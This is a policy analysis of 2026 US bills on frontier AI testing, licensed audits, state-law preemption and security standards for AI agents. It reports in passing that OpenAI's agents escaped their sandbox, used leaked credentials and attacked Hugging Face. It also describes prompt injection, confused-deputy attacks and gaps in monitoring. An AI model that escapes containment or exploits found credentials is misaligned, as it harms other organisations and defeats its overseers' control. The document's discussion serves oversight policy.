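Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability, current or after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition includes systems that combine several models. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed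 to run it.

*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes this as "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The bill makes access mandatory but does not require the NSA to reach a finding before release. The agency would share security guidance based on its tests, but developers could ignore it. The bill also creates a public database of AI safety and security incidents, but reporting would be voluntary, and the bill would not require a developer to tell anyone if its agents attacked another company.

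Developers would also have to enter their frontier models in a federal registry before release, but the bill's fines apply only to those that fail to give the NSA access. They start at $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. A developer would first get seven days to avoid a fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company could therefore skip the review, wait for a warning and then comply without paying anything. The developer of an open-weight model could not fully withdraw it, because people would already have downloaded copies.

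Warner's bill would let companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, test an unreleased model against their own kinds of systems in a secure NSA facility. The other two bills appear to lack this useful feature. The companies would learn what the model could do to their systems before attackers got it. Three weeks is a short time to fix any weaknesses they found, but it is better than learning of them on the day of release.

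| | American AI Security Act | S. 2938 | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | NSA | Energy Department | NSA |
| Models covered | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models that perform highly at dangerous tasks, or could after modification |
| Time for review before release | 30 days, or 60 with the extension | None stated | At least 21 days |
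| Could a bad result hold up release? | Generally yes, until the developer carries out the recommendations | No | No |

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner has since tried to pass a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, notes that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency. Cruz was negotiating an AI bill of his own at the time, so he did not oppose all AI legislation.

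### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Cruz negotiated with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By 10 September the talks seemed close to a result, and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

Reuters described the plan on 14 September, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Under the plan, AI developers would have a "duty of care", meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand evidence that they were doing so and send government auditors to test their products. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

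Under a duty of care, unlike a fixed review period, the government would not examine every model, but it could ask any developer at any time to justify its precautions. In principle, this could cover how a company runs its tests as well as what it sells. But the idea depends on what "reasonable" means, which Reuters could not determine.

Warner was reviewing the senators' bill in mid-September but did not endorse it. He told Reuters that much of it concerned reports after an incident (*'I'm not a doomer'*). "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said. His description is hard to reconcile with the account of government auditors and powers to block models, but the negotiators may have changed the draft between the two reports. Klobuchar's statement supports the account of a stronger bill, since she wanted developers to work with government experts who would test models.

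The three senators had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks by mid-October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* This was the last reported step, and Congress had already left Washington for the election campaign.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, Politico reported on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Outside evaluators, whom the company could pay, would have to warn the department within 72 hours of finding such a risk.

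Anthropic had a clear reason to want a judge involved. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government, and argues for a course between such shutdowns and doing nothing. The models were Anthropic's, and the company suspended them when the administration imposed export controls. That gave it good grounds to ask Congress to set out when such a shutdown can happen and who decides.

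The test in Anthropic's draft would be very hard to meet before a release, though, because the evidence at that stage usually consists of benchmark scores and laboratory attacks. These can show that a model is able to cause serious harm, but seldom that the harm is imminent. A judge applying the draft literally might have to allow the release and wait for signs of an actual plot. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

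The American AI Security Act instead puts the burden on the developer, which must wait and then satisfy the NSA. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the agency briefly hold any release and requiring a judge's approval for a longer hold. The judge would need a lower standard than imminent catastrophe, such as strong evidence that the model could help cause a catastrophe.

### Secrets, clearances and companies that refuse

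Supporters of compulsory testing concede that the leading companies have cooperated so far. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer said that Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview showed that "good actors" would work with the government, but that no one could count on every company doing so. This is the best argument for a mandate, since the government would learn least about the companies with the most to hide if testing were voluntary. Warner's office adds that only a few known models are thought to have the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that the law should be ready before more developers catch up.

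Gottheimer also argues that the government has to run the tests itself. On 17 November he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A tester without a clearance can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but judging whether that would give a hostile state anything it does not already have requires access to intelligence. In weapons tests, an outsider may not know whether a model's answer is correct because the correct answer is classified.

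Congress can solve the problem of security clearances without excluding independent experts. Warner's bill would have the government sponsor members of a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, including experts from outside government, for Top Secret clearances. S. 2938 provides for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. METR and other evaluators have more experience testing for loss of control than most agencies, so a review that drew on both evaluators and agencies would probably be better than one by either alone.

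Giving the job to the NSA also creates a conflict of interest. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems, and either bill would give it early access to some of the most capable hacking tools. When it used an unreleased model to find a flaw in widely used software, it would have to decide whether to report the flaw or exploit it. Neither bill's main procedure determines which it should do, though Warner's bill orders a review of how the government's existing procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, handles flaws related to AI.

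The Congressional Research Service has warned that model details in federal systems would attract hackers. The warning applies even more to model weights, because a thief could run them without safeguards. Reviewers could reduce the danger by testing a model on its developer's machines, but they would then depend more on the company they were checking.

### Delay, staffing and China

Developers' main practical objection is delay. A full 60-day review could use up about a quarter to a half of the lead in hacking ability that AISI thinks the best closed models have over open-weight ones. It would also delay defenders' access, though a law could let selected defenders use a model during the review. The voluntary scheme makes its trusted partners wait until the government has had its turn.

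If a mandate delayed only American companies, customers might also turn to Chinese open-weight models that no American agency had reviewed. S. 2938 covers anyone who releases an advanced system, including an open-source one, for use in American commerce, but its daily fine would be harder to enforce against a company in China.

Gottheimer has so far responded with a separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which he introduced on 1 October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. It would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies and criminals could still use the models. Gottheimer says his testing bill is meant to help America "win the race the right way". Warner wants the United States to work with China and other countries. An international agreement would reduce the disadvantage if it succeeded,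 but it would take far longer than a domestic law.

Some opposition also comes from a preference for small government. Representative Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, told Reuters that he wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and let the private sector compete first.

Staffing is a more serious problem, because the deadlines can't be met without enough people. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that S. 2938 provides no new funding for the Energy Department's programme. It also predicts that the programme would turn into active regulation, because developers would face penalties from the start for withholding information. That may well be true, and the sponsors say the programme should inform permanent rules.

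Congress is considering more money for cybersecurity, mostly for defence. A Senate proposal released on 12 November would give CISA about $2.68 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, $77 million more than the year before. At least $5 million would pay for AI-enabled security tests of civilian agencies. CISA would not test frontier models before release, and the agency tests would not cover them, so a testing mandate would need its own budget.

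### What would count as a pass?

The most difficult question for a mandatory review is which results should stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, raises this question about OpenAI's plan for a federal framework. It found that the plan's evaluations, outside audits and conditions on government purchases all rely on methods that do not yet exist. It says the plan presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves out the first steps.

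The criticism applies to Warner's July bill too. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough to count as a frontier model, but would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting. The duty to give the NSA access has no separate start date, so for at least the first months a developer would have to guess whether its model was covered, with a fine of $100,000 a day for guessing wrong. Because the definition includes models that someone could modify to be dangerous, a cautious company might submit nearly every model.

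The uncertainty in the American AI Security Act is what the NSA would recommend. The agency might ask a company to fix one safeguard, or it might recommend a change so drastic that the company could not sell the model. A company in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, would worry about this most. The Commerce Department's rules could limit the risk by listing the kinds of recommendation the NSA may make and giving developers a way to appeal.

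Writing a fixed score into the statute would be worse, because hacking benchmarks go out of date quickly. Congress could instead require the NSA to publish its criteria and explain each decision to the developer. The agency would still have a lot of discretion, but developers would at least know what they had to show.

### Harm that happens before any release

None of the three bills would clearly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review triggered by release would not have happened. An NSA review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, might have found that it was good at hacking, but OpenAI already knew that. A model review would not examine the company's sandbox or how its staff respond to alerts, which is where OpenAI failed.

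S. 2938 comes closest to covering such a case. It counts anyone who takes steps to start training an advanced system as a developer, and developers would have to take part in the programme before release. The programme would also collect data on loss of control and on deception by AI systems. But the bill covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company could argue that this excludes a model it never meant to sell. Even if the bill applied, the Energy Department's containment protocols would be recommendations, so companies would not have to improve their sandboxes.

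Senator Warner warned in September that "swarms of AI agents might jump the fence" and take over a bank, water system or hospital, but his July bill sets its compulsory check at the point of sale. The bill also asks the new board to recommend cybersecurity measures for developers. It covers systems that combine several models, which would let testers examine agents working together. That definition might not include many copies of one model, which were most of the problem in July.

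A review at release could even encourage companies to keep their most capable models in-house for longer. They could use these models for research or to train smaller products and submit only the products, so the NSA would examine the safer part of their work. To prevent this, Congress would have to require review once a developer begins using a model extensively inside the company, which is roughly when the state laws require developers to carry out their own review.

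Government testing can also cause harm, as AISI's incident in July showed. A mandate should therefore set security requirements for the government's test environments as well as the companies'. S. 2938 provides for classified testing but sets no such requirements.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. By June 2026, S. 2938 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee and had only two cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938*. The American AI Security Act went to two House committees in November, too late for either to do much with it. Gottheimer expects the next Congress to start with national security and critical infrastructure, because "we're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one".

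The November elections improved his chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56-44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which has a Republican among its three leaders.

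The change of majority will probably matter most on the Senate Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 has been since it was introduced. Cruz will lose the chair, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She has argued that federal agencies should lead the testing. On 7 October she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

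Democrats still have to agree on who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. The American AI Security Act alone involves the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA, which answer to different committees.

President Trump is the bigger obstacle. In September he said existing powers were enough, which Reuters took to mean he would not sign new rules. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, if every member voted and every Democrat agreed.

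Trump could still change his mind, because his September accord with AI companies left open the possibility of a law and his Super Intelligence Force has yet to report. Sponsors could also add a testing requirement to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Congress wrote the NSA's AI centre into law that way in 2024, and lawmakers from both parties are trying to use this year's bill to tighten controls on chip exports. A short, classified review run by the NSA would fit in such a bill more easily than a broad duty of care.

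## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed private auditors

The bills that would require federal testing depend on an agency having enough skilled staff. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would instead give most of the checking to private organisations. The Commerce Department would license them, and the largest AI developers would have to hire and pay one. The bill would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and this provision has drawn more opposition than the audits.

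### From a 269-page draft to a bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first version for comment on 4 June 2026. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* ran to 269 pages and covered subjects as varied as teacher training and liquid cooling. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up because as many as eight House committees would have had jurisdiction over it. In July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

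The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, called the agents' escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

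The plan changed substantially in seven weeks. The table compares the June draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
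| Who oversees the system | CAISI, with $300 million over three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with registration fees but no other funding |
| Emergency orders to suspend a model | No section on them | Yes, by the commerce secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate how companies develop models | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
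| Expiry | After three years, unless Congress renews it | None |

The July bill also has a middle tier. A developer counts as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The spending test brings in companies that have raised billions but sell little. Because both conditions must hold, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the framework and audit rules, but it would still have to report incidents and publish a report with each release.

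All the tiers use the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The Under Secretary could raise this number but not lower it, so as training methods improve, the bill would cover fewer of the models that matter unless Congress lowered the threshold.

### Frameworks and incident reports

Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, as they must under state law. Unlike under state law, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks and would then review them every year. Under state law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework. A federal minimum would limit that if the Under Secretary made it demanding.

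Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the requirement that large developers summarize internal risks every three months also follow state law. Fines would reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, whereas state penalties do not increase daily.

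The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, though it does not define the phrase. This fixes the flaw that kept the July attack out of California's reporting rules. If the models involved were large enough, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack under the bill. It might also have had to report the message board that its staff discovered on 27 June. That report would have been due on 30 June, a week before the run that led to the attack. The June draft was broader, since it also counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures.

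### Two audits, and how they differ from a test

The July bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own framework. This compliance auditor would have to meet the same independence rules as in Illinois but would not need a licence.

The very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", or licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and fixes were good enough, for models used internally as well as those on sale. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks warranted it.

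A capability evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have found that the model was good at hacking, but it would not have examined OpenAI's key decision to let the 27 June run continue. The two audits would have examined that decision, and neither requires a hacking test. A compliance auditor would have asked whether OpenAI's framework told staff to stop the run after such an alert. A licensed verifier would have asked whether a framework that allowed the run to continue was adequate.

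The verifier could still test models. A licence applicant would submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it proposed to use and explaining how it would keep them up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. This is a sensible way to handle hacking benchmarks that last only months, because Congress would not have to write any test into law.

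The verifier's standard is harder to defend. A company passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two models with the same chance of enabling a disaster could get different verdicts because one was more useful. A computer security specialist has no special expertise in deciding how much medical research justifies a given risk to a power grid. Developers can also always describe enormous benefits.

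The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The company could impose confidentiality and security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The compliance auditor would have weaker rights, as in Illinois.

### What follows from a bad report

The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary its response, including that opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

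The company could be fined for refusing access, skipping an assessment or failing to publish. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but lists them among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it is unclear whether they could bind a developer. A company could face fines and a court injunction for breaking its own framework or the federal minimum, but if it had broken neither, it could publish a highly critical report without acting on it.

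The government could step in directly only if the risk was imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, even without a referral. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

- **Provisional order.** The secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
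- **Final order.** The secretary must make a written finding that the risk is imminent. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs.

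Until a final order replaced a provisional one, judges could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company might lose a month and a half of sales to an order that a court would have thrown out. Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to persuade a judge first. That is the better protection against a vindictive administration, but it could be too slow, because agents can go from breaking in to having administrator access in hours, as they did at Hugging Face. A compromise might let the secretary act at once and require a judge to review the order within days.

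The bill gives companies one safeguard against the kind of shutdown Anthropic experienced in June. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit would apply only to actions based substantially on that risk, so an administration could still use export controls by saying it was worried about foreign access.

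### Hacking ability and groups of agents

Like the state laws, the June draft left out cyberattacks that people supervise, such as the 2025 espionage campaign. H.R. 9925 adds assistance in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Verifiers of the largest companies would therefore have to consider whether a model could give human hackers dangerous help. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", and it excludes help that is publicly available. The 2025 attackers relied mostly on open-source tools, so a developer could argue that its model had only automated the use of publicly available tools.

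The bill does not mention harm by several agents acting together, and it keeps the state laws' "single incident" wording, with the same limits. Verifiers would not have to run hundreds of agents together and watch what they do. The Under Secretary could add such a test to the minimum requirements for assessments, and a verifier could include one in its plan.

A verifier might well have noticed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring without any such test, by asking which internal runs the monitors covered. But it might not have asked in time, because audits run on a six-month cycle and only two months passed between the agents' first messages and the attack. The duty to report early warnings may help more in a case like this than the regular audits, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

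### Paid by the companies they check

The most obvious objection is that each company chooses and pays its own verifier. Few developers would qualify for the top tier, so a verifier might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. Each client could switch to a more lenient verifier. The bill does not require companies to change verifiers after a set number of years.

Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because public companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have a similar role. An applicant for a verifier's license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and follow conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits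 for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

The best protection is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The rule would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, but they may also fill their reports with minor warnings, mainly to protect themselves.

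Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers. The bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. A small non-profit could hardly take on this work without some protection, since one mistake might lead to a billion-dollar claim. But the bill could have capped damages instead of removing nearly all liability.

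Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition should produce better methods, but it also rewards the verifiers that are easiest to work with. If the Under Secretary assigned each company a verifier and collected the fee, companies would still pay for verification but would not choose who judged them.

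### Too few auditors

Verifying a frontier developer takes people who understand model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and many of the people who understand model testing work for the developers. Requiring independence from the industry shrinks the pool further. Even the outside reviewers of the July attack accepted free access to OpenAI's models for their work. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether help like this disqualifies an applicant, and a strict rule could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

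The bill would address the shortage partly by giving very large developers a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with "capacity to accept an engagement". Licensed firms could also subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for the result. With 180 days for the licensing rules, a year for hiring and six months for the first report, the first assessment could arrive two years after the bill became law, or later if no firm qualified quickly.

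The wording of that deadline is a mistake. A single verifier able to take one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If no others had qualified by the end of that year, the remaining companies would be breaking the law through no fault of their own. The period should start only when there are enough verifiers for all the companies that need one.

### Overriding the states

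Both versions offer the industry one set of rules in return for accepting federal duties. An earlier proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws included no such duties, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The June draft met resistance anyway. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, among the critics of the draft's treatment of state law. Two technology trade associations supported it. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter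 that the industry would use the three-year freeze to challenge state measures in court and have them struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah legislature. He had proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. The White House, also Republican, told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

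In July the sponsors narrowed the override of state laws but dropped its time limit. According to Trahan's office, the June version would have overridden California's laws on training-data summaries and on watermarks for AI-made content. The July version overrides only state laws on catastrophic risk, so the California laws would probably survive. It also preserves state rules on minors, state purchasing and the use of AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on laws of that last kind. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

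The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's main targets. But the text bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations". California could argue that duties it has enforced since January 2026 are not new, and a court would have to settle the point.

A bigger problem is that the clause has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Companies would not need a federal framework for another year, and the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to open the channel for incident reports. If the clause covers existing laws, developers could go months without any general duty to report incidents to a government, unless someone's life was in danger. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

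*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, calls it a bold bet to displace named state laws with a federal law that might not survive court review. It also criticizes the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident but does not protect an employee who does so from being fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objects to this omission and to the displacement of state laws. The bill would not override California's own whistleblower rules, so staff there would still have some protection.

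The industry's case for a single rulebook rests on cost. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is a poor argument for this bill in particular, because most state laws other than the three frontier laws would remain in force under the July text. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, so complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one.

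### The November rewrite and the SAFE AI Act

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not yet the text, of a new version that would turn the override into a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Lau and colleagues note that Politico reported the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

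If the federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, it would not risk replacing working state laws with slower federal ones. California could also go ahead with its experts' proposal for independent testing throughout a model's development, which the July text would probably block as a form of outside evaluation.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $500 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require it to undergo an annual audit, but the July bill would not, because the developer has spent too little on AI. The Illinois law is broader in this case, but the federal bill has much higher fines. A court could reach opposite answers depending on whether it compared the laws duty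 by duty or as a whole. Trahan's final text needs to specify which method applies.

The same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. Outsiders would check their work, violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

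The outline closely resembles Trahan's new version, and it too would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, nine months after the White House had opposed Fiefia's bill there. The bipartisan sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so the outline shows their goals, but what companies would have to do was not yet settled.

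If the bill set a minimum standard instead of overriding state law, the industry would also lose most of what it would have gained from the deal. Developers would take on federal duties and still face any stricter state rules. President Trump, who would have to sign the bill, ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits. A bill that covered only those subjects and left state law alone until the federal audits were running would avoid the worst of the dispute.

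## The Stop Rogue AI Act and security standards for AI agents

The bills on testing and audits regulate the companies that train AI models. But a hospital or bank that uses AI agents may not know how many are running on its network or who installed them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026, two months before they introduced their testing bill. Under the act, NIST would write standards for finding agents, checking who is behind them and cutting off their access.

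### What the bill would require

The bill's standards would help an organisation keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and allow or revoke their access at any moment, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) also lists tamper-proof logs and ways to evaluate how secure and reliable an agent is. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to create the standards.

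Most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal contractors would have less choice. Gottheimer's office says the bill requires contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin says it would push companies bidding for new contracts to meet the standards. If compliance became a contract condition, a company that fell short could lose the work. If it were only an expectation, officials could overlook a preferred supplier's failure to comply. Neither account mentions a fine.

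The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks, though voluntary, often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers ask for.

Under the bill, a company with no federal contracts could go on running unidentified agents, so Gottheimer exaggerates when he says, according to the news agency IANS, that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". His other comparison, with a licence plate, is more accurate, because a plate helps a crash victim find out who is responsible but doesn't prevent the crash.

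### How each control works

An agent inventory is a list of every agent on a network, in a form that software can read and update. A useful entry would name the person responsible for the agent, the model it runs on, the tools it can use and the accounts it can log in to. The list has to be updated continuously because employees can start agents themselves and suppliers can build them into other products. Without an inventory, an agent can run for months with nobody responsible for it.

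An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own login is hard to list because its activity on the network looks like the employee's. NIST warned about this in an August blog post, which @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises in Japanese.

An agent identity is a credential that belongs to only one agent. In a strong version, the agent's software signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the receiving system checks the signature. Many early users instead give an agent their own password. If a doctor does this and the log shows that the doctor's account opened 4,000 patient files, nobody can tell whether the doctor or the agent opened them.

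Tying credentials to an identity also makes them less useful to thieves. A technique called DPoP ties an access token to a key that only its rightful holder has, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found online in July would have been useless to them if protected this way, unless the users had exposed the keys as well.

Proving who built an agent is harder. A signature shows that the holder of a key sent a request, but someone still has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular company, as certificate authorities do for websites. Verifying the company also doesn't show that its agent is safe.

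Least-privilege access means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. People often have far more access than they use. An agent that inherits all of a person's access can work through many systems in minutes, delete data by mistake, or find forgotten credentials that give it even more access.

Ordinary software with fixed rules should decide whether to grant each request, because a model can be manipulated. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The hidden text may get the model to request the payroll database, but a fixed rule can still block the request. The weak point is access that the agent legitimately has, which an attacker can exploit through a "confused deputy" attack, where someone without access gets a program with access to act for them. Biometric Update's *NIST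 sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST believes stopping this takes several controls in combination.

Monitoring compares an agent's actions with its permissions as it acts. Asking a person to approve each step keeps them involved, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. NIST compares this to the fatigue that repeated login prompts cause. It points to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops an agent that departs from it.

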